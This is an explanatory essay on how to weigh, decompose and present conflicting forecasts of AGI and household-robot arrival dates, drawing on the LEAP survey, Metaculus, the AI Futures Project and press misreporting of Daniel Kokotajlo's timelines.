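A reader can give some forecasters more weight than others. In the 2022 tournament, for example, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Averaging these probabilities with equal weights gives 5%. Weighting experts 79% and superforecasters 21%, based on their forecasts of the olympiad gold medal, gives 7.3%. Averaging log odds with equal weights gives 3.1%, so the choice of averaging method matters about as much here as the choice of weights.

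The weights given to different forecasters often hardly change the average. LEAP's experts and superforecasters had conditional medians of 2050 and 2047, and switching from equal weights to 79–21 moves the average by less than a year. Weights matter most for forecasters who disagree widely, such as Kokotajlo and the sceptics, but none of them has a long enough track record to justify a particular weighting.

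### How much of the spread is disagreement?

Judging by the LEAP data, finding the best forecaster would remove only about half of the uncertainty, at least by one measure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to each expert's 25%, 50% and 75% answers and mixed the curves into one pooled distribution. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the distribution's variance, a measure of spread based on squared distances from the mean, and uncertainty within individual experts accounted for the other 49%.

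The split uses a standard identity, which says that total variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. If two forecasters have means of 2035 and 2045 and a standard deviation of 5 years each, the average of their own variances is 25. Their means are each 5 years from the joint mean of 2040, so the variance between them is also 25. The total variance is 50, and the pooled standard deviation is 7.1 years. Learning which forecaster to believe would remove half of the variance but reduce the standard deviation by only about 30%, to 5 years.

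LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which includes each expert's uncertainty, was wider, from 7.3% to 34.6%. The median of the experts' 25th percentile forecasts was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentile forecasts was 28%. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading that pair as an ordinary confidence interval, because the two medians can come from different people. They also say the pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one.

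The even split is an average over questions from LEAP's first three surveys, none of which was about the year of AGI, and the split varies a lot between questions. In Karger and colleagues' data, disagreement accounts for only about 16% of the variance in experts' forecasts of US economic growth in 2030, but 62% in AI specialists' forecasts of the share of Americans in the labor force in 2050. The figure for AGI dates may well be closer to 62%, because forecasters are divided into camps. Variance is also an awkward measure for AGI dates, because a forecast that gives some probability to "never" has no mean. It is better to calculate the split for forecasts of the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year.

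### When there is no conversion

The LEAP survey gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what *percentage of panelists* would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. This is often reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it can't be used directly as a probability. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that many respondents probably misread the question because it was long and complicated. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected its wording but says the problem doesn't affect its main findings.

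The published 23% is compatible with any probability from zero to about 46% that a majority of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% will choose it thinks a majority has no chance of doing so. Another expert might see a 46% chance that just over half will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will, which also averages to about 23%. The zero-to-46% range doesn't account for experts who answered a different question from the one asked. No formula can recover what the experts meant, so the panel would have to answer a new question, as titotal recommends.

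Other dates can't be put on a common scale because they lack the necessary information. Hassabis's range and Bank of America's 2060 come without probabilities, so treating either as a median is a guess, and Brooks's earliest dates are only lower bounds. Meeting the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft doesn't imply reaching the other kinds of AGI, or vice versa, and nobody has published a lag between them. A reader could assume one, but the resulting date would be the reader's own forecast rather than OpenAI's.

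## How should conflicting dates be presented?

Reports have to show forecasts that can't be put on one scale side by side, listing the event, the date of the forecast and the assumptions with each predicted year. Most reporting errors happen earlier, when a writer copies a number without the question the forecaster was answering. The quickest way to catch such an error is to check the original questionnaire or the forecaster's own post.

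### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake with its own survey. Its first LEAP report, in November 2025, presented a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario for 2030, but 23% was the share of panelists expected to choose that scenario. A footnote also described the figure as a probability, although the question in the questionnaire, 72 pages later, was about the percentage of panelists.

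Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, so the average share they expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalizes squared errors. Under a rule that penalized errors in proportion to their size, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. The same belief could therefore appear in the data as 36% or 20%, or as 23% if the expert misread the question, as at least one superforecaster has said he did.

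The institute soon corrected the wording, but it had a decent reason for asking the odd question. In 2030 people may still argue about whether progress was "rapid", but researchers can count votes and score the forecasts. If the institute had also asked each expert for their own probability, readers would have had the number they wanted.

The conditions attached to a forecast are just as easy to miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 write-up, the heading over the AGI results gives a median of 2050, but the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 appears only in the text below.

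### A nine-month-old revision reported as news

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 12 October 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article dates the revision to January, but its present-tense headline could make the change seem new. It later gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, a more advanced milestone than AGI.

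The same date appears in older articles, with a different event attached.

| Source | Date | Event and year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI: December 2030 |
| Irish Examiner, reprinting *The Guardian* | January 2026 | "Superintelligence": 2034 |
| Capacity | By March 2026 | Superintelligence: around 2034 |
| Voss, headline | October 2026 | AGI: 2034 |

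The error became harder to see with each step away from the source. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* calls 2034 the new "horizon" for superintelligence. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* cites "reporting from multiple outlets" and has much the same wording as the October article.

The year 2034 probably wasn't Kokotajlo's forecast for anything, even in January. According to the AI Futures Project, its website then showed the model's results for Eli Lifland's inputs by default, and several newspapers mistook them for Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035, so "AGI in 2034" was close to his forecast. The 2027 starting point came from the common mistake of confusing Kokotajlo's most likely year with his median.

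Voss quotes Kokotajlo's remark, from a November 2025 post, that progress was "somewhat slower" than in his scenario. In the same post, Kokotajlo gave his forecast at the time as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". By the time of the October article, he had moved his dates earlier twice. The April update from the AI Futures Project moved his AGI median about a year and a half earlier, and by August it was November 2028, more than five years before the date in the headline.

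The group accepts some of the blame, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on its website. It also tried to get the newspapers to correct their stories. One of the authors told readers that the AI Futures Project had written to every outlet's contact address, and that the only one to reply had denied making a mistake. Writers therefore can't assume that a surprising date in the press would have been corrected if it were wrong.

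### A date with no event

The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review of the field, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee's critique points out. Going back to the report therefore doesn't clarify what it meant by AGI.

The 2027 prediction was ordinary in late October under Metaculus's weaker definition of AGI, because it matched the users' median forecast. Under LEAP's definition it would be extremely early, since the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Because the prediction doesn't define AGI, a supporter and a critic could each claim in January 2028 to have been right. Anyone who repeats it should say that it has no definition rather than supply one.

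### One forecast in five formats

For example, a journalist could present Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder (the version based on coding uplift) in at least five ways.

| Format | What readers would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One date | October 2027 | Looks far more certain than it is |
| Range | November 2026 to May 2031 | Hides where in the range the event is most likely |
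| 10% date | A one-in-ten chance by November 2026 | Easy to mistake for a prediction of 2026 |
| Table by event | Automated Coder, October 2027; Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2028 | Needs a definition for every row |
| Full curve | The chance for every month | Takes time and practice to read |

A range is better than a single date, but readers may assume that its midpoint is the best guess. The midpoint of this range is February 2029, 16 months after the median. Printing the median inside the range prevents this mistake. The range also needs its percentage, here 80%, because "between 2026 and 2031" would be a very different forecast as a 50% interval than as a 95% interval.

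A range is harder to interpret when it covers several people. "Experts expect AGI between 2028 and 2050" might mean that every expert is unsure, or that half are confident of 2028 and half of 2050. FutureSearch's chart avoids this ambiguity by giving each forecaster a separate line, with a median and an approximate interval at up to four points in time. Readers can see how unsure each forecaster is, how much the forecasters disagree, and which way their forecasts have moved.

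That much detail has drawbacks. The chart rounds the dates when forecasts were made, so some January 2026 forecasts appear under "late 2025". It also leaves out most of the famous people in AI, who rarely give precise forecasts and hardly ever update them. And when a row of arrows points the same way, readers may be tempted to assume the trend will continue. Everyone on the chart who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch's author admits he felt he knew which way he would next revise his forecast, and adds that a good forecaster who feels this should revise it now.

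Full curves lose the least information, but readers can still take the wrong date from them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update found that the group's website gave Kokotajlo's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher as June 2028 on one page and November 2028 on another. The dates probably differ because one came from a single run of the model with every input at its median, and the other was the median of thousands of runs. Very few newspaper readers would work that out, and they shouldn't have to.

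For forecasts that really conflict, a table organized by event is usually best, because readers see that the events differ before they compare the years. The table is more useful with a concrete example of each event. For instance, a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update asked what a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by July 2029 would mean for mechanical engineers, and whether such an AI could design a robot that wins a university competition if people did all the physical work. The reply was yes. Most people would probably learn more from that exchange than from the formal definition, and it gives them a specific claim to dispute.

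A revised date should also be presented with the reason for the change. One reader of the January correction said that the forecasters' disagreements with their past selves would be more interesting than the new dates. For instance, Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder must handle coding tasks three years long, but in April he cut that to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. Knowing this, a reader who wasn't impressed by that model can ignore that part of the change.

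### When to lead with the 10% year

The median is a poor planning date when being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. Suppose preparing costs $1 million and fully prevents a $10 million loss. Preparing is then worthwhile once the chance of arrival passes 10%, so the deadline is the year by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival. A $50 million loss would lower the threshold to 2%, and a $2 million loss would raise it to 50%, making the median the right date. Preparation also takes time, so a government that needs three years to pass a law and hire inspectors has to start three years before its deadline.

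Campaigners for a pause in AI development use this argument. One wrote in 2026 that, with the whole world at stake, governments should set the deadline for a treaty at the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which he put at 2026. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, nobody would plan around the median date.

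The logic is sound if the consequences are anything like that unequal, but the number is much weaker. It came from a page that combines Metaculus questions with prediction markets, and its 80% interval began in 2027, which leaves 10% for anything earlier. But the combined forecasts draw on Metaculus's weaker question, whose tests include SAT problems and an Atari game. One critic replied that a system could pass those tests without being dangerous. The campaigner answered that a single system able to pass all four could do much else, including AI research. He may be right, but that claim needs its own probability. If only half of such systems could do AI research, a 10% chance of a system passing the tests by a given year would mean a 5% chance of a dangerous one by then.

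The early end of a forecast is also the part people know least about. In the same discussion, another participant put the chance of AGI by the end of *2035* at much less than 1 in 10,000. Forecasters who roughly agree on a median can still differ several-fold on the chance of arrival next year, and there are few past cases to check their estimates against.

Headline writers can easily turn "a 10% chance by 2026" into "AGI in 2026". If 2026 then ends without AGI, the forecaster looks foolish, despite having given that outcome a 90% chance. A few such years could make people ignore the next warning. An article should therefore lead with the 10% year only when it is about a particular decision, and it should give the median in the same sentence, as in "one chance in ten by 2028, even odds by 2034".

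For home robots, the late end of the forecast is often more useful. Someone deciding whether to move to a flat without stairs, or to count on a machine for help in old age, loses most if the robot comes late. Metaculus users gave a 75% chance that the reliable household robot would arrive by June 2038, and even that robot wouldn't need to be able to help someone out of bed to count. Someone who only wants help with ironing can use the median, because a delay of a few years would do them little harm.

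### How people interpret probabilities

Phrases are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. In a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, participants assigned different numbers to the same common probability phrases. A writer who reports Hassabis's "very good chance" should quote it without converting it to a percentage, because any percentage would be the writer's own.

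A reader of the AI Futures correction suggested a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase stands for an agreed range of probabilities. That would make forecasters more consistent with one another, but newspaper readers who haven't seen the definitions would still interpret "likely" as they do now. Printing the probability next to the word is simpler.

Numerical forecasts can also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. When people answered in percent, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw some examples for comparison, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

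One of the LEAP report's authors thinks this is mainly a problem with very small probabilities, and a forecast near 50% would probably move much less. The survey also tested how people state probabilities, which isn't quite the same as how they read them. Still, many people evidently have no firm sense of what a small percentage means until they can compare it with something. This matters most for the early years of an AGI forecast, where the percentages are small. Some comparisons also push readers toward an answer, as lightning may have done here, so it is safer to use a neutral one, such as saying that a 10% chance is slightly less likely than flipping three heads in a row.

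Wording can change answers even among specialists, as the 69-year gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations" showed. A presenter can't correct for that, but can print the question that was asked beside each forecast date.

Readers also react differently to open disagreement. The AI Futures Project publishes a separate forecast for each of its three authors. One reader of the August update found this odd and wrote that if the authors couldn't persuade each other, studying their work wouldn't change his own view much. Another found it interesting that three people with similar information predicted such different speeds. These are only two anecdotes, but the first reaction is natural, and a merged date would have avoided it only by hiding the disagreement. It helps to explain why the forecasts differ, because "Lifland is later than Kokotajlo" sounds like a difference in temperament. Readers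 can weigh a reason, such as that Lifland's forecast is later partly because he thinks training data may run short.

### Ten forecasts side by side

This table uses the most recent figures given in the earlier sections, as of early December 2026. "None" in the median column means the source gave no year with a 50% chance.

| Forecaster and event | Stage | Median | Interval | Condition | Made | Interest |
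|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI** | | | | | | |
| Metaculus: AI passes four easier tests | Demonstrated | September 2027 | 50% interval starts September 2026 | None | Late October 2026 | No direct stake; users follow AI closely |
| AI Futures Project: AI matches top experts at nearly all mental work | Demonstrated, perhaps only inside a company | None | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author | Nobody deliberately slows the work | 10 November 2026 | Known for *AI 2027* |
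| Hassabis: AI with the full cognitive range of the brain | Not stated | None | 2028–2029, no probability | None stated | October 2026 | Runs an AI company |
| Metaculus: AI passes four harder tests, one with a robot | Demonstrated | November 2030 | 50%: March 2028 to October 2036 | None | Late October 2026 | No direct stake; users follow AI closely |
| LEAP experts: most panelists agree that AI on sale beats very good professionals at nearly all desk work | On sale | 2050 | 50%: 2039 to 2065 | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) | April–May 2026 | Mixed; some work for AI companies |
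| **Home robots** | | | | | | |
| 1X: first NEO reaches a customer | On sale | None (target) | By the end of 2026 | None stated | October 2025, repeated since | Sells the robot |
| Metaculus: reliable robot for many chores | Dependable | August 2032 | 50%: April 2029 to June 2038 | None | November 2025 | No direct stake; only 53 forecasters |
| Brooks: affordable robot gets around almost any US home | On sale | None (lower bound) | 2035 or later | None | January 2018 | His company makes other kinds of robot |
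| Morgan Stanley: 10% of US homes own a humanoid | Common | None (projection for 2050) | None | Prices fall to about $50,000 | May 2025 | Bank with investing clients |
| Bank of America: 1.9 billion humanoids in homes worldwide | Common | None (projection for 2060) | None | Technical and regulatory hurdles fall | March 2026 | Bank with investing clients |

Only three of the ten rows have both a median and a full interval. The table should show the gaps in the other seven, because filling them with guesses would make a sales target look like a forecast.

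The interest column isn't a list of accusations. It tells readers which way an error would probably lean, if there is one.

A paragraph that states the conflict correctly could read:

> In late October 2026, Metaculus users gave even odds that an AI would pass a set of four tests, including assembling a model car with a robot, by November 2030. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel answered 2050 for AI that beats very good professionals at nearly all desk work, assuming it comes this century. The dates differ partly because the tests differ and partly because different people were asked. For home robots, a year-old Metaculus forecast gave even odds of a reliable one by August 2032. Morgan Stanley's 2050 date is for humanoids in a tenth of US homes, so both robot dates can be right.

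It gives five dates or periods, with an event for each predicted year. An editor who needs to shorten it should cut a whole forecast, with its event and date, and leave the others complete.

Some people will still ask for one date. Which date to give them depends on how they will use it, because a minister drafting a law needs the early end of the forecast and someone planning for old age needs the late end. If they are just curious, one sentence can give them the median: "Forecasters on Metaculus said in October that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by November 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving after October 2036." For robots, the sentence would give August 2032 as the median for a reliable one and mention that the forecast dates from November 2025.

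Each date should be attributed to whoever predicted it. "Experts say 2030" would be wrong, since the LEAP panel's experts say something quite different, and 80,000 Hours compared five kinds of forecaster and found none of them especially reliable. When space is short, Kokotajlo's old answer, "Around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", is a good model. It fits in a headline and would have been a much better one than "AGI back to 2034".
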